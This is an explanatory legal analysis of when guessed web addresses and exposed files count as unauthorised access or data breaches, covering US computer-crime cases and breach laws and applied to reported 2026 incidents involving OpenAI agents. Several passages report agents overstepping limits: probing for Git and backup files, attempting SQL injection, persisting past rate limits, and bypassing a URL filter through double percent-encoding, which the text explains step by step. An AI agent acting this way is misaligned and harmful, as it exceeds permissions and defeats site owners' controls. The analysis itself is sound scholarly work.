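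Kerr notes that trespass statutes rarely explain which entrances people may use. People know from shared norms that they may enter a shop through its front door during opening hours but not down its chimney. Norms online are less settled, and public opinion is of limited help in clarifying them. Kerr cites a survey by Matthew Kugler that asked respondents to rate, from one to six, how far various people were authorised to use a computer as they had. An employee who checked the weather at work for personal reasons scored only 2.32, yet 60% of respondents thought he deserved no punishment.

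Kerr therefore wants courts to choose the best rules and let the norms follow. Grimmelmann objects that this is no longer really an appeal to norms. He thinks Kerr conflates whether the owner in fact agreed with whether the law should treat the owner as having agreed. Craigslist plainly had not agreed to 3Taps' visits, but Kerr argues that someone who publishes to the whole world shouldn't be able to use criminal law to exclude one reader. Similarly, if someone guesses a file's address, a court can accept that the agency never agreed to release the file and still treat it as having agreed because it left the file open.

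Goldfoot and Bamzai point out that physical trespass and the US computer law both require proof that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised. This requirement protects people who find a file by accident, but it doesn't determine what makes access unauthorised. Something other than the person's knowledge must do that, and knowing that the owner would be annoyed is not enough. The requirement also favours people who avoid finding out whether access is authorised, and it is hard to apply to agents, whose operators may learn of a request months later, if ever.

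### Eight cases

The table applies the four tests to some invented cases, arranged roughly by how far the requester departs from ordinary use of a website.

| Case | Past a barrier? | Did the owner mean to publish? | Do web norms allow it? | Did the requester know it was off limits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A page with a link on the home page | No | Yes | Yes | No, it wasn't |
| An old annual report, its name guessed from a newer one | No | Usually | Yes | Usually not |
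| Another customer's bill, one serial number away from the requester's own | No | No | Disputed | Perhaps not at first |
| Statistics uploaded the evening before release | No | Not yet | Disputed | Yes, if they knew the release time |
| A staging site (a test copy of a website) without a login | No | Not there | Disputed | Often, from its name |
| A private folder behind a long random link | Arguably | Only to people with the link | Disputed | Depends how they got the link |
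| Another route to data after a refusal | Depends on the refusal | Depends on the refusal | Disputed | They knew about the refusal |
| A public form that a visitor uses to run instructions on the server | Yes | No | No | Almost certainly |

Kerr's test gives the same result for the first five cases because none involves authentication. The customer's bill is the first case that is objectionable under the owner test, and most of the real arguments are about the cases between that one and the last row.

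When addresses contain serial numbers, the second request may matter more than the first. Someone who changes a digit out of curiosity or by mistake may not know what will appear. After seeing a stranger's bill, they know what the next number will probably bring up, so it is much harder to believe that the second request was innocent, even though the server handles both the same way.

The embargoed statistics will be public at the same address by morning, so they are confidential for only a few hours, but someone could profit by trading on them in that time. If the site announces a release time, Grimmelmann would count the announcement as evidence of what the owner allows, because he considers the owner's words as well as the server's settings. Kerr would probably treat it like terms of use, which he thinks may support a contract claim but don't make a visitor a trespasser.

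It is harder to tell whether a staging site is open to the public. Its name may suggest that it is meant for staff, but companies also publish test versions for customers to try, and much of the content may already be on the main site. A reasonable visitor could easily think that a page of last year's figures there was public, but would have less excuse for opening a page of next month's figures.

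Nobody is going to guess a properly random link to a folder, so in practice outsiders get in when the link leaks. A person who finds it in search results has good reason to think the folder is public, but someone who copies it from a colleague's screen doesn't. The link seems to deserve the same treatment as a key, because the owner chose a string that strangers couldn't guess and gave it to particular people.

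A 404 error often just means that the address is wrong, and anyone would try another spelling. A 403 is a clearer refusal, while a rate limit, which turns away a visitor who sends requests too quickly, means "slow down". Kerr thinks repeated bans on a person's accounts can amount to telling them to stay away for good. His example is the activist Aaron Swartz, who was downloading academic articles in bulk over the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network. According to the indictment, administrators blocked his guest accounts one after another, and he then connected his laptop directly to the network in a basement closet. Kerr says his access was unauthorised by that point.

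The order of the table is a poor guide to harm. If changing a serial number brings up someone's medical history, it may do more damage than running commands on a server that holds only published tables.

Correctly guessing a file's address does not by itself show that the file was restricted. There must also be a limit that a reasonable visitor would recognise, such as a login or a string that works as a key. A refusal aimed at the visitor or the data should usually count, as should a record that obviously belongs to someone else. Kerr would reject that last example and many of the refusals, and his worry about arresting people for browsing is a good reason to keep criminal penalties narrower than this test.

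### Where the 2026 incidents fall

The mildest cases are the visits to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the US Census Bureau, at least on OpenAI's account. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that the models accessed publicly available information. At the SEC, OpenAI found no use of credentials, no access to non-public information and no changes to data. It added that notifying an organisation does not mean there was a security incident. These visits are close to opening a linked page, as are the three Australian interactions that Marles called normal.

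The agents that tried different year numbers in US Department of Education addresses used the same technique as someone changing a serial number, but they got published statistics instead of somebody's bill, so there is little question about what the owner wanted or what the requester knew. The attempted SQL injection that followed belongs to the last case in the table.

Anyone who knows enough to ask for Git files or a backup script knows that they aren't there for visitors, so the requests to Climate Reanalyzer for such files differ from the harmless guess at an old annual report, despite looking similar at first. There would still be no barrier under Kerr's test. Under the other three tests, the requests are worse than a visit to a staging site, although they apparently failed.

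Majid and colleagues found agents using test sites that fit the staging-site case almost exactly. The example is mild, though, because the data was apparently public.

The best example of agents trying another route after a refusal comes from UNCTAD's main statistics portal. *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes findings by Rowan Howard-Jones, an engineer who considers it highly likely that OpenAI ran the agents. Between 13 April and 19 June, the agents tried many possible values in the site's data interface to find working addresses. They used an access key, but the site's own data viewer sends that key with every request, so the key did not restrict access.

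The site blocked one common type of request to an address ending in "Facts". The agents got round this by writing the word as "F%2561cts". In web addresses, a percent sign and two characters can stand for another character. For example, %25 means a percent sign and %61 means the letter a. Decoding "F%2561cts" once gives "F%61cts", and decoding it again gives "Facts". A filter that decodes only once won't match the blocked word, but software behind it that decodes again will still find the data.

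Nobody does this by accident, so the agents were plainly working around a block. It is less clear what UNCTAD meant to block. The agents also got index data from the site by submitting forms, which send a different type of request, so UNCTAD may have been restricting how visitors requested the data rather than who could have it. All of the data was public. Howard-Jones stopped short of calling the activity hacking, and compared the agents to someone "that won't take 'no' for an answer". That seems about right, and it makes this case much less serious than the worst ones.

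Two of the New South Wales cases are described too vaguely to classify. According to Xinhua's *Australian state reports second OpenAI website breach* (2026), the state government said that an agent "entered" a National Parks application containing historical fire data, and that investigators had found no unauthorised access to personal information. "Entered" could describe anything from opening a public page to running commands. The report gives even less detail about how an agent affected the crime statistics bureau.

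### Why the Medicare case sits at the far end

The Medicare agent used no password, and there is a credible argument that it did nothing unusual. Martin found that when Services Australia added a login page in March 2025, it also turned on guest access, which signed in every visitor automatically. The archived code may also explain other suspicious details. It exposed internal server paths, which might account for the "internal file names". The portal had for years saved temporary chart images when visitors asked for charts, which might account for the files the agent wrote. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the reporter it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

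When the article appeared, neither OpenAI nor the government had publicly explained the technique. Ordinary chart images don't explain the test file in the notice that Information Age quotes, or the vulnerability that Services Australia confirmed. If only such images were involved, the incident would be similar to the linked page.

Guest access gave the agent permission to use the reporting form, but not for everything the form could be made to do. The closest precedent is the worm that Robert Morris, a graduate student, released in 1988. It spread partly through a flaw in an email delivery program that any computer on the internet could use. An appeal court upheld his conviction, in part because he had not used the program for its intended function. Grimmelmann would word the test as "what a reasonable user would have understood as its intended function", so that an owner's secret purposes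 don't count. A reasonable user of the Medicare form would expect to choose a year and a state, not to give the server commands.

Kerr reaches the same result for SQL injection, which he likens to entering a building through a window or a chimney. His rule fits this case slightly less well, because a portal open to guests has no authentication to bypass, so he relies instead on the visitor making software do something outside its intended function. That brings him close to Grimmelmann, and it is why all four tests give the same result. Security testers also write a file and read it back to check that a flaw works. If a person did this, it would be strong evidence that they knew what they were doing.

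iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* conflicts with the notice, in which OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. If iTnews is right, the agent may have obtained something more dangerous than statistics. The incident's place in the table would stay the same, since it depends on the method.

### Do thousands of harmless requests add up to something else?

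Grimmelmann uses an 1871 Alabama case to show the limits of consent. A shopkeeper left a box of matches on the counter and let people take individual matches to light their pipes. A man named Mitchum took the whole box, and the court upheld his conviction for larceny.

A website is different because copying a file leaves the original in place, but visitors can still use up a server's capacity. Grimmelmann suggests that courts could assume that the owner of a public site agrees to harmless automated copying, but not to copying that causes data loss or crashes the computer. Neither of the big cases of 2026 seems to have come close to causing such harm. The Department of Education saw no effect from the 200,000 requests it received, and the 16,000 UNCTAD scans averaged about one every six minutes.

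A leak can also become more harmful as records accumulate. One customer's email address is a small leak, but the more than 100,000 that Auernheimer's program collected would make a useful mailing list for a fraudster. Collecting published school statistics doesn't add this risk, because anyone can already get the full set.

Persistence is evidence of what the requester knew, because a typing error can explain one wrong digit but not ten thousand consecutive numbers. UNCTAD's site refused 82 of the agents' requests because they came too fast, and Riley reports that the requests continued. A person would learn from even one such refusal that the owner had set a limit. Kerr would probably call the limit another speed bump, and he'd have a point about criminal law, but an owner could still reasonably object to a visitor who ignored it.

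Agents make it harder to judge whether someone has made too many requests, because a company can set hundreds of them the same question and each may make only a few. If the requests are counted separately for each agent, none has made too many. It makes more sense to count them together when one operator has set the agents the same task, since the site has to handle all of them.

The ordinary requests to the Department of Education, even together, amount to heavy and rather inconsiderate use of a public service. The injection attempt was a different kind of act, though it needed only a few extra characters in a single address.

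## How does an exposed file differ from a data breach?

The owner of an exposed file may have to report a data breach even if the visitor who found it did nothing wrong. Security staff and journalists usually mean an intrusion when they say "breach", but in data protection law the word can also cover a mistake by the organisation that holds the data, such as sending a patient's test results to the wrong person.

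News reports on the Medicare incident use "breach" in the security sense. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, call the incident a breach and add that the agents did not access individuals' medical records. The term is reasonable if an outsider ran commands on the server, as OpenAI's notice described. But a privacy regulator would want to know whether the outsider obtained anyone's details, and so far that does not seem to have happened.

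An exposure, an intrusion and a data breach can each happen without the other two. In this table, "data breach" means a breach involving personal information, as it does in most privacy laws.

| Case | Exposure | Intrusion | Data breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An unlinked draft of a statistics report sits on an open server | Yes | No | No |
| An outsider runs commands on a server but reads only program settings | No | Yes | No |
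| A clinic emails one patient's results to another | No | No | Yes |
| A stranger opens an unlinked list of patients | Yes | No | Yes |
| A thief copies patient records using a stolen password | No | Yes | Yes |
| An unlinked list of patients sits on an open server, and nobody opens it | Yes | No | Depends on the law |

### What counts as a breach in five sets of rules

Article 4(12) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security leading to" results such as the loss or destruction of personal data or "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" it, whether accidental or unlawful. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that a security incident can arise from an organisation's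 own handling of data, without an outside attacker.

The US health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, apply to most health providers and insurers and to contractors that handle patient data for them. The current text of eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009) defines a breach as "acquisition, access, use, or disclosure" of health information that the rules don't permit and that compromises the information's security or privacy. The provider must presume a breach unless it can demonstrate a low probability that someone has compromised the information.

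California's general breach law is narrower. California Legislature's *SB 446* requires a business to notify residents when it knows, or has good reason to believe, that their unencrypted data was "acquired by an unauthorized person". The underlying definition, given in LexBlog's *California amends breach notification statute* (2025), also requires "unauthorized acquisition", so disclosure alone is not enough. California Legislature's *AB 825* applies the same test to state agencies.

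US federal agencies have their own instructions in M-17-12, a memorandum the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in January 2017. It defines a breach to include a loss of control over personal information in which someone other than an authorised user "accesses or potentially accesses" the information.

Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme, part of the Privacy Act, covers most federal agencies, private health providers and larger companies. They must report "unauthorised access to, or unauthorised disclosure of" personal information if a reasonable person would conclude that it is likely to cause someone serious harm. An organisation that acts quickly enough to prevent the harm doesn't have to notify anyone.

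These definitions give different results for the patient list that nobody has opened:

| Rules | Operative words | Is the unopened list a breach? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" | Perhaps, but the owner may not have to notify anyone |
| HIPAA | "acquisition, access, use, or disclosure" | Presumably, unless the owner can show a low probability of compromise |
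| California | "acquired by an unauthorized person" | No |
| M-17-12 | "accesses or potentially accesses" | Yes |
| Australia | "unauthorised access to, or unauthorised disclosure of" | Possibly, if serious harm is likely |

The disagreement is largely about what counts as disclosure. Under HIPAA's general definitions, disclosure includes "provision of access" to outsiders, which fits an open file quite well. Australia's privacy regulator takes a similar view when an organisation makes information accessible to outsiders and gives up effective control of it.

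The EDPB seems more lenient. In one of its examples, a web hosting company discovers a flaw that lets any user see any other user's account details. The EDPB says that if there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, a notifiable breach "may not have occurred". The site owners would probably still have to record the flaw, and they may have broken their separate duty to keep the data secure.

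"Unauthorised" also has a different meaning here than in the debate about computer trespass. Even if Kerr is right that an open file is open to everyone, his argument defends only the visitor. The patients haven't agreed to anything, and the clinic can't waive their privacy by misconfiguring its server. A court could therefore clear someone who guessed a file's address while a regulator fines the file's owner.

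### An unlinked spreadsheet of 500 patients

Suppose a clinic employee saves a spreadsheet of 500 patients' names, birth dates and diagnoses in the public folder where the clinic keeps its leaflets. On 1 June, an AI agent looking for waiting times guesses the file's name and opens it. The company that runs the agent notices and emails the clinic proof on 10 June.

This is a breach under all five sets of rules, if they cover this kind of clinic, even though nobody has broken into anything. M-17-12, for example, would apply only if the clinic belonged to a federal agency. In Australia the clinic would have to consider whether serious harm was likely, and it would be hard to rule that out when the file links diagnoses to names.

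California's narrower wording makes little difference, because a server answers a request by sending a copy, so opening a file on the web normally means acquiring it. The argument that software is not an "unauthorized person" looks weak, because the copy ends up on computers that the agent's operator controls, and a company is a person in law.

In each case the clinic has to assess what happened and do the notifying:

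| Rules | Whom the clinic notifies | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | The privacy regulator | 13 June, where feasible |
| GDPR | Patients, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |
| HIPAA | Patients and the US health department | Without unreasonable delay, and by 9 August |
| California | Patients | 10 July |
| M-17-12 | The agency's own privacy officials, then patients if the agency decides the risk warrants it | No fixed date for telling patients |
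| Australia | The privacy regulator and patients | As soon as practicable |

The GDPR deadline for notifying the regulator is 72 hours after the clinic becomes "aware", which the EDPB defines as being reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The EDPB would treat the clinic as aware on 10 June because the operator sent proof. If the email had been only a vague tip, the clinic could have investigated briefly first. The clinic would probably have to tell the patients as well, since the EDPB considers harm likely when a breach involves health data.

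Australian organisations similarly get up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach, but the clinic has little left to assess once it has proof. In California, organisations have 30 days from discovery to give notice. This limit took effect on 1 January 2026 and allows delays for police work or to determine a breach's scope, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025). Licensed clinics in the state also have a stricter duty. They must report unauthorised access to medical information to both the patient and the state's health department within 15 business days, according to the code on FindLaw. Regulations from 2021 widened the exceptions to this duty, according to Foley & Lardner (2021).

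The clinic's reporting duties also depend on the number of patients affected. With 499, it could wait until after the end of the year to report the breach to the US health department. With 501, all living in California, it would also have to inform prominent media outlets under HIPAA and send the state's attorney general a sample of its letter. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that California's threshold is more than 500 residents.

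If an outside company hosts the clinic's website and notices the problem, it must tell the clinic. Under the GDPR, it should do so without first judging how serious the risk is, because that is the clinic's decision.

HIPAA lets the clinic avoid notifying anyone if it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The clinic must consider at least how sensitive and identifiable the information is, who received it, whether anyone acquired or viewed it, and how far the risk has been reduced. The named diagnoses and the completed download count against the clinic. In its favour, the recipient came forward voluntarily and might promise in writing to delete the file. If the recipient is an AI company, the promise would need to cover saved records of the agent's work and any training data made from them. The clinic would also struggle to use HIPAA's exception for recipients who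 could not reasonably have kept the information, because an agent's operator may well log everything the agent reads.

Suppose the spreadsheet contains only totals, such as the number of patients with each diagnosis in each region. None of the five sets of rules would normally apply, because nobody can identify a patient from the totals. The Medicare case seems to be of this kind. Services Australia might have to report an intrusion under cyber security rules, but on the evidence so far it has no patients to notify.

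Very small totals are an exception. If the table shows one person over 90 with a rare disease in a small town, the neighbours may work out who it is. HIPAA requires the clinic to consider the likelihood of re-identification, and statistical agencies often hide small counts to reduce that risk.

### What server logs can settle

A clinic that discovers the open file itself will start by checking its server logs to learn how long the file was there, how many times the server sent it, and where the requests came from. The EDPB recommends software that analyses logs for irregularities. Such software could easily miss a single guessed request, so the clinic would probably have to search the logs for the file's address.

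If complete logs show requests only from the clinic's own staff, the clinic has a good argument that HIPAA doesn't require it to notify anyone, and it has nothing to report under California's general law. Under the GDPR, it would still be wise to record the incident and the reasons for not reporting it. A federal agency in the same position would still have a breach, because the definition in M-17-12 includes potential access.

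A successful request from a stranger suggests a breach, although the log won't show whether anyone read the file. If a search engine's crawler made the request, the clinic should check whether the file has appeared in search results. Many sites also use outside networks that keep copies of files and send them directly to visitors, so the owner's server may have no record of some downloads.

Logs are often incomplete. Suppose the spreadsheet was open for a year, but the clinic deletes its logs after 30 days. Under HIPAA the clinic has the burden of proof, and it would have trouble showing that nobody opened the file in the other eleven months. In California the same gap may help the clinic, because without logs it may have no particular reason to believe that anyone acquired the data. The California result seems backwards, since an owner with worse records has less to report.

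The GDPR is less clear. The EDPB wants organisations to report the loss of an unencrypted USB stick even though they often can't tell whether a stranger has read it. But this is because the organisation no longer has the data, whereas an exposed file is still on the owner's server. The missing logs could themselves be a problem, because the EDPB considers the ability to detect breaches essential to security.

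Under HIPAA, a breach counts as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known of it "by exercising reasonable diligence". If the June download was obvious from the logs and nobody checked them until September, the 60-day deadline may already have passed.

The visitor sometimes has the best records of what was accessed. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's records revealed more than Services Australia's own test did. An owner may therefore have to ask an agent's operator how many files the agent opened. The operator's own duty to give notice is a separate matter.

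### Fines for files that anyone could open

Regulators have penalised several organisations over files that strangers could get without hacking. Two of the clearest cases come from France's data protection regulator, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL).

SERGIC, a property company, let people applying to rent homes upload documents such as identity cards and tax notices to its website. In 2018 a user told the CNIL that changing a number in a web address brought up other applicants' files. CNIL inspectors tried it and downloaded thousands of documents. SERGIC had known about the problem since March but did not fix it until September. The CNIL fined it €400,000 in 2019, partly for keeping the documents of unsuccessful applicants too long.

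Optical Center, a chain of opticians, exposed customers' invoices to anyone who entered the right address, because its site did not check that the customer had logged in. Some invoices included details of people's eyesight. The CNIL fined the company €250,000 in 2018. A year later France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €200,000, ruling that the CNIL had not taken account of how quickly Optical Center fixed the fault.

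The largest exposure was at First American Financial, an American company that insures buyers against defects in a property's title. It gave customers web links to documents about their transactions, and each link contained a serial number. Anyone who changed the number could open someone else's document. This exposed more than 800 million document images, some with bank account or Social Security numbers. The company's security staff had found the flaw months before a journalist reported it in May 2019 but had not fixed it.

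New York's financial regulator brought charges against First American in 2020 and settled them for $1 million in 2023. According to the charges, the company's own analysis showed that automated programs had accessed more than 350,000 documents without authorisation in under a year. So it made no difference to the regulator whether a person or a bot had sent the requests, and there's little reason to think it would treat an AI agent more leniently.

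In 2021, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised First American a further $487,616 because, it said, the company had no adequate procedures for telling executives about security flaws its staff had found. The executives who made public statements about the exposure had not known that staff had found the flaw earlier.

St. Joseph Health, a California hospital group, bought a server with a file-sharing program whose default settings let anyone on the internet open the files. Search engines indexed them, and records of 31,800 patients were publicly reachable for about a year, until February 2012. The group paid the US health department $2,140,500 in 2016 to settle the case.

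A more recent settlement involved far fewer exposed records. In July 2025, Deer Oaks, a mental health care provider, agreed to pay the health department $225,000. A coding error in a trial version of its patient portal had left 35 patients' discharge summaries publicly accessible, and search engines had stored copies. The settlement also covered a later attack affecting more than 170,000 people, in which an intruder claimed to have taken data and demanded payment. It is unclear how much of the sum was for the open files.

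The penalties weren't closely related to the number of files. St. Joseph Health paid about $67 per patient, while First American paid the two regulators less than a fifth of a cent per document. The comparison is rough because the laws were different and one figure counts patients while the other counts documents. In most of these cases, the regulators were mainly concerned with weak security or a slow response, and none of them needed to show that an intruder had broken in.

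An owner that hides an exposure risks a second penalty. The EDPB notes that regulators can penalise a failure to notify separately from the poor security that caused the breach. The failure to notify can by itself bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

### Would people get too many warnings?

If every exposed file led to a notification letter, people might soon stop reading the letters. Many would concern files that perhaps only one search engine had visited, and recipients could do little in response. AI agents may make this worse by finding files that would otherwise go unnoticed until someone deleted them.

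The EDPB takes the problem seriously and calls it "notification fatigue". Under the GDPR, the owner must record every breach, tell the regulator unless a risk to people is unlikely, and tell the people themselves only if a high risk is likely. Australia's serious harm test also means people aren't notified of minor cases. The objection is stronger in California, which has no harm threshold, though its acquisition test excludes files that nobody took.

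EU governments also want to reduce the number of breach reports regulators receive. In June 2026, a draft of the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) proposed that organisations notify the regulator only when a breach is likely to cause high risk, though they would still have to document other breaches. The position governments agreed in October would also extend the notification deadline from 72 hours to 96, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its own position, so the existing rules still apply.

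The higher threshold would save a lot of paperwork, but it would leave more of the decision to the organisation that made the mistake. An owner with incomplete logs and a reputation to protect has an obvious reason to decide that the risk was low. At present, a regulator hears about many doubtful cases and can order the owner to warn people. Under the draft, it might never learn of these cases unless it asked for the owner's records or someone complained.

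Notification fatigue is a good reason not to write to 500 patients about an exposed file when complete logs record no one opening it. It is a much weaker reason not to tell a regulator, whose staff handle such reports as part of their job, and it does not justify skipping the written record. If a copy of the spreadsheet turns up a year later, that record may be the only way to find out which patients were in it.

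## How have United States courts treated guessed addresses?

No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether guessing the address of an open file is a crime. One man went to prison for helping to collect email addresses by guessing web addresses, but a court threw out his conviction because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. Later decisions make a conviction for opening an unprotected file look unlikely, though none involved a guessed address.

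### The words of the statute

Congress first passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1984 to deal with hacking into government and financial computers. According to the text on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, the Act punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains certain kinds of information, including information from any federal department or agency or from any "protected computer". That term now covers practically every computer on the internet. It includes foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communications, so an Australian government server could qualify.

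Congress defined "exceeds authorized access" but not "without authorization". A person exceeds authorized access when they have permission to use a computer and use that access to get information they are "not entitled so to obtain". For example, a stranger who breaks into a university's records system acts without authorization, while a student who logs in to their own account and then gets into the folder of next week's exam papers exceeds authorized access.

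A public web server doesn't fit this scheme well, because anyone may use it without an account. A prosecutor could argue that someone who guessed a file's address had no permission to reach that part of the server, or that they exceeded their permission to visit the site. Either way, the prosecutor would have to show that the file was off limits.

A separate provision protects any "nonpublic computer" of a federal department or agency. It would be hard to apply to the server behind a public website, though a test server meant only for staff might count as nonpublic.

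A basic violation carries up to a year in prison, or five if the offender committed it to further another crime. Victims can also sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. The same statutory wording applies in criminal and civil cases, so a ruling in a business dispute over copied prices can affect later prosecutions.

### Tour codes on a travel website

EF, a company that sells educational trips for students, published its prices on its website. In 2000 Explorica, a new competitor founded partly by former EF employees, hired a firm called Zefer to write a program to collect them. According to the appeals court's opinion in *EF Cultural Travels v. Explorica, Inc*, the program used tour codes whose meaning the public would not readily understand. It sent more than 30,000 inquiries to the site and downloaded 60,000 lines of data over two runs. Explorica then undercut EF's prices.

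Explorica's method was close to what AI agents did on the US Department of Education's site in 2026, when they put code numbers directly into addresses. In 2001 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, upheld an order against Explorica because it had probably exceeded its authorized access. But the court relied on a confidentiality agreement that an Explorica vice-president had signed while working for EF. He had then passed on what he knew about the site. An outsider who worked out the codes from a few addresses would not have broken any such agreement.

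Zefer, which hadn't signed anything, appealed separately. The trial judge had asked whether the program's use of the site fitted the parties' "reasonable expectations". In *EF Cultural Travel BV v. Zefer Corporation*, Boudin (2003) rejected that test for the First Circuit. He called it "highly imprecise" and said a website that wanted to ban scrapers (programs that copy data from sites) should say so, as quoted by Internet Library, an online digest of such cases. He kept the order against Zefer in place, but only because Zefer was not allowed to help Explorica do what the court had forbidden.

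This helps people who guess addresses, since the owner of an unlinked file has usually stated no explicit restriction. But Boudin also accepted that a restriction can be implicit, as with a password, and assumed that a sentence on a web page could make access unauthorised. The Supreme Court has since cast some doubt on that assumption, without ruling it out.

### Early press releases and guessed identity numbers

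Companies send announcements to Business Wire, a distribution service, shortly before publication. In November 2005 the SEC sued Lohmus Haavel & Viisemann, an Estonian investment firm, and two of its employees. The SEC alleged that the defendants had become Business Wire clients, used a "spider", or crawler, to access more than 360 releases before publication, and made at least $7.8 million by trading on them.

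This is the American case closest to the statistics uploaded the evening before release. The Estonians' crawler could presumably work out addresses that no page had linked to yet, but the defendants settled, so no court made findings about that. The case also involved accusations of securities fraud rather than violations of the CFAA, which the SEC can't enforce in court.

The fraud theory is hard to apply to guessed addresses because a person who types one doesn't normally lie to anyone. In 2009, in another SEC case, the appeals court in New York considered a man accused of hacking into a server to read a company's results early. It held that lying about one's identity to get into a computer is deceptive, but thought that exploiting a weakness in the code might be theft rather than deception.

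In *United States v. Phillips* (2007), the Fifth Circuit upheld the conviction of Christopher Phillips, a University of Texas student, for accessing a staff training site without authorization. Phillips had written a program that entered one possible Social Security number after another into the site, and had collected the personal details of more than 45,000 people. The site used the number as its login, so Phillips was guessing passwords, even though a Social Security number makes a poor one. If a court thought that the number in a web address worked the same way, *Phillips* could be used against anyone who changed that number.

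### The iPad email addresses

*United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer* (Chagares, 2014) describes how AT&T, which supplied mobile data for Apple's new iPad, simplified logging in for its customers in 2010. When a customer opened the login page, AT&T's servers looked up the 19- or 20-digit number of the iPad's SIM card and sent the browser to a web address containing that number. The page there already had the customer's email address filled in, so the customer only had to enter a password.

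Daniel Spitler found this out while trying to use an iPad SIM card in another device. AT&T's servers opened the page only for browsers that identified themselves as an iPad's, so he changed his browser to do the same. He then changed one digit of the SIM number in the address, and a stranger's email address appeared. He wrote a program, which he called the "account slurper", to repeat this step, and Andrew Auernheimer, whom he knew from internet chat rooms, helped him refine it. Between 5 and 8 June it collected 114,000 email addresses.

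Chagares describes the program's method as "guessing at random", although changing a number by one digit each time is closer to counting. Auernheimer emailed journalists about the discovery, and AT&T fixed the fault as soon as some of them asked about it. He also gave the list to a reporter at the news site Gawker, which published a few redacted entries.

Prosecutors in New Jersey charged Auernheimer with conspiring to violate the CFAA and with identity fraud. His lawyers asked the trial court to dismiss the charges, arguing in part that the CFAA did not cover what he had done. Wigenton (2012) refused in *USA v. Andrew Auernheimer*. A jury convicted him, and Wigenton sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

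The Third Circuit vacated Auernheimer's conviction in April 2014 because the trial had been held in the wrong district, New Jersey. Auernheimer had been in Arkansas, Spitler in California, and the servers in Texas and Georgia. About 4,500 of the email addresses, roughly 4% of the total, belonged to people in New Jersey, but the crime consists of accessing a computer and obtaining information, and nobody had done either there. The court said that the appeal raised novel issues "of great public importance" but that it needed to decide only where the trial should have been held.

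The court commented on the substance only in a footnote. Prosecutors had relied on New Jersey's computer crime law to make the offence a felony, and that law required them to prove that someone had got past a code-based or password barrier. Chagares wrote that the court didn't have to resolve the point, but that the trial had produced no evidence that the slurper breached "any password gate or other code-based barrier". It had taken information that AT&T had "unintentionally published" on a public login page.

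Those two words describe an exposed file well, and defence lawyers will probably quote them. Their legal force is limited, though, because the footnote interprets a state law and the court didn't need it to decide the case. The U.S. government had argued in its brief that the pair violated code-based restrictions. Its argument was stronger than it would be for most unlinked files, because AT&T's servers checked the browser's name. The judges recounted how Spitler had changed that name and still found no evidence of a barrier, so they presumably didn't count the check as one.

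The trial judge and jury in Auernheimer's case treated changing the number in a web address as a crime. The appeals court overturned his conviction without deciding whether they were right, and prosecutors never tried him again.

### Gates that are up or down

The Supreme Court interpreted the CFAA's main phrases for the first time in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for about $5,000. He used his own valid login, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. The Court had to decide whether using the database for a forbidden purpose exceeded his authorized access.

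The dispute was over the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain". The government took it to mean the circumstances, so that an officer entitled to the data for police work was not entitled to it for a bribe. The Congressional Research Service explains that the justices rejected this reading because it would cover any limit "appearing anywhere", including one in a private agreement. They took "so" to refer back to using a computer that one has permission to access. Van Buren could get the licence records with his login, so he had not exceeded his access, whatever his motive.

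Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for a six-to-three majority, called this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", as quoted by SCOTUSblog. A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and the same is true of particular areas within it.

This does not settle the matter for unlinked files. The server sends the file to anyone who requests it, which suggests that the gate is up. But in footnote 8, which Lawfare quotes in a discussion of the ruling, the Court said it "need not address" whether only technological limits count, or also limits in contracts and policies. Lawfare also notes that footnote 9 seems to suggest authentication might be the deciding factor. A login page is a gate on any reading, but a notice saying "staff only" may not be one. Neither footnote deals with an address that nobody has published.

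Zhao (2023), in *Gates of Computer Trespass*, argues that the test doesn't work well because the Court never defined the gates, and proposes that the test cover both barriers in code and checks on a user's identity. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* is less critical. It says that letters and terms of service might still close a gate, but that lower courts will probably read the metaphor narrowly.

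### Pages with no gate at all

hiQ Labs collected public profiles from LinkedIn, the professional networking site, and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop and tried to block its programs. hiQ went to court first and won an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking it. After *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, which again sided with hiQ.

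According to the Ninth Circuit's summary of *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), the concept of access "without authorization" does not apply where a site generally requires no permission but refuses "a particular person—or bot". The law firm Goodwin (2022) likens a computer's access limits to gates, which a user either has permission to pass or doesn't. A public website has no gate, so nobody can pass one wrongfully.

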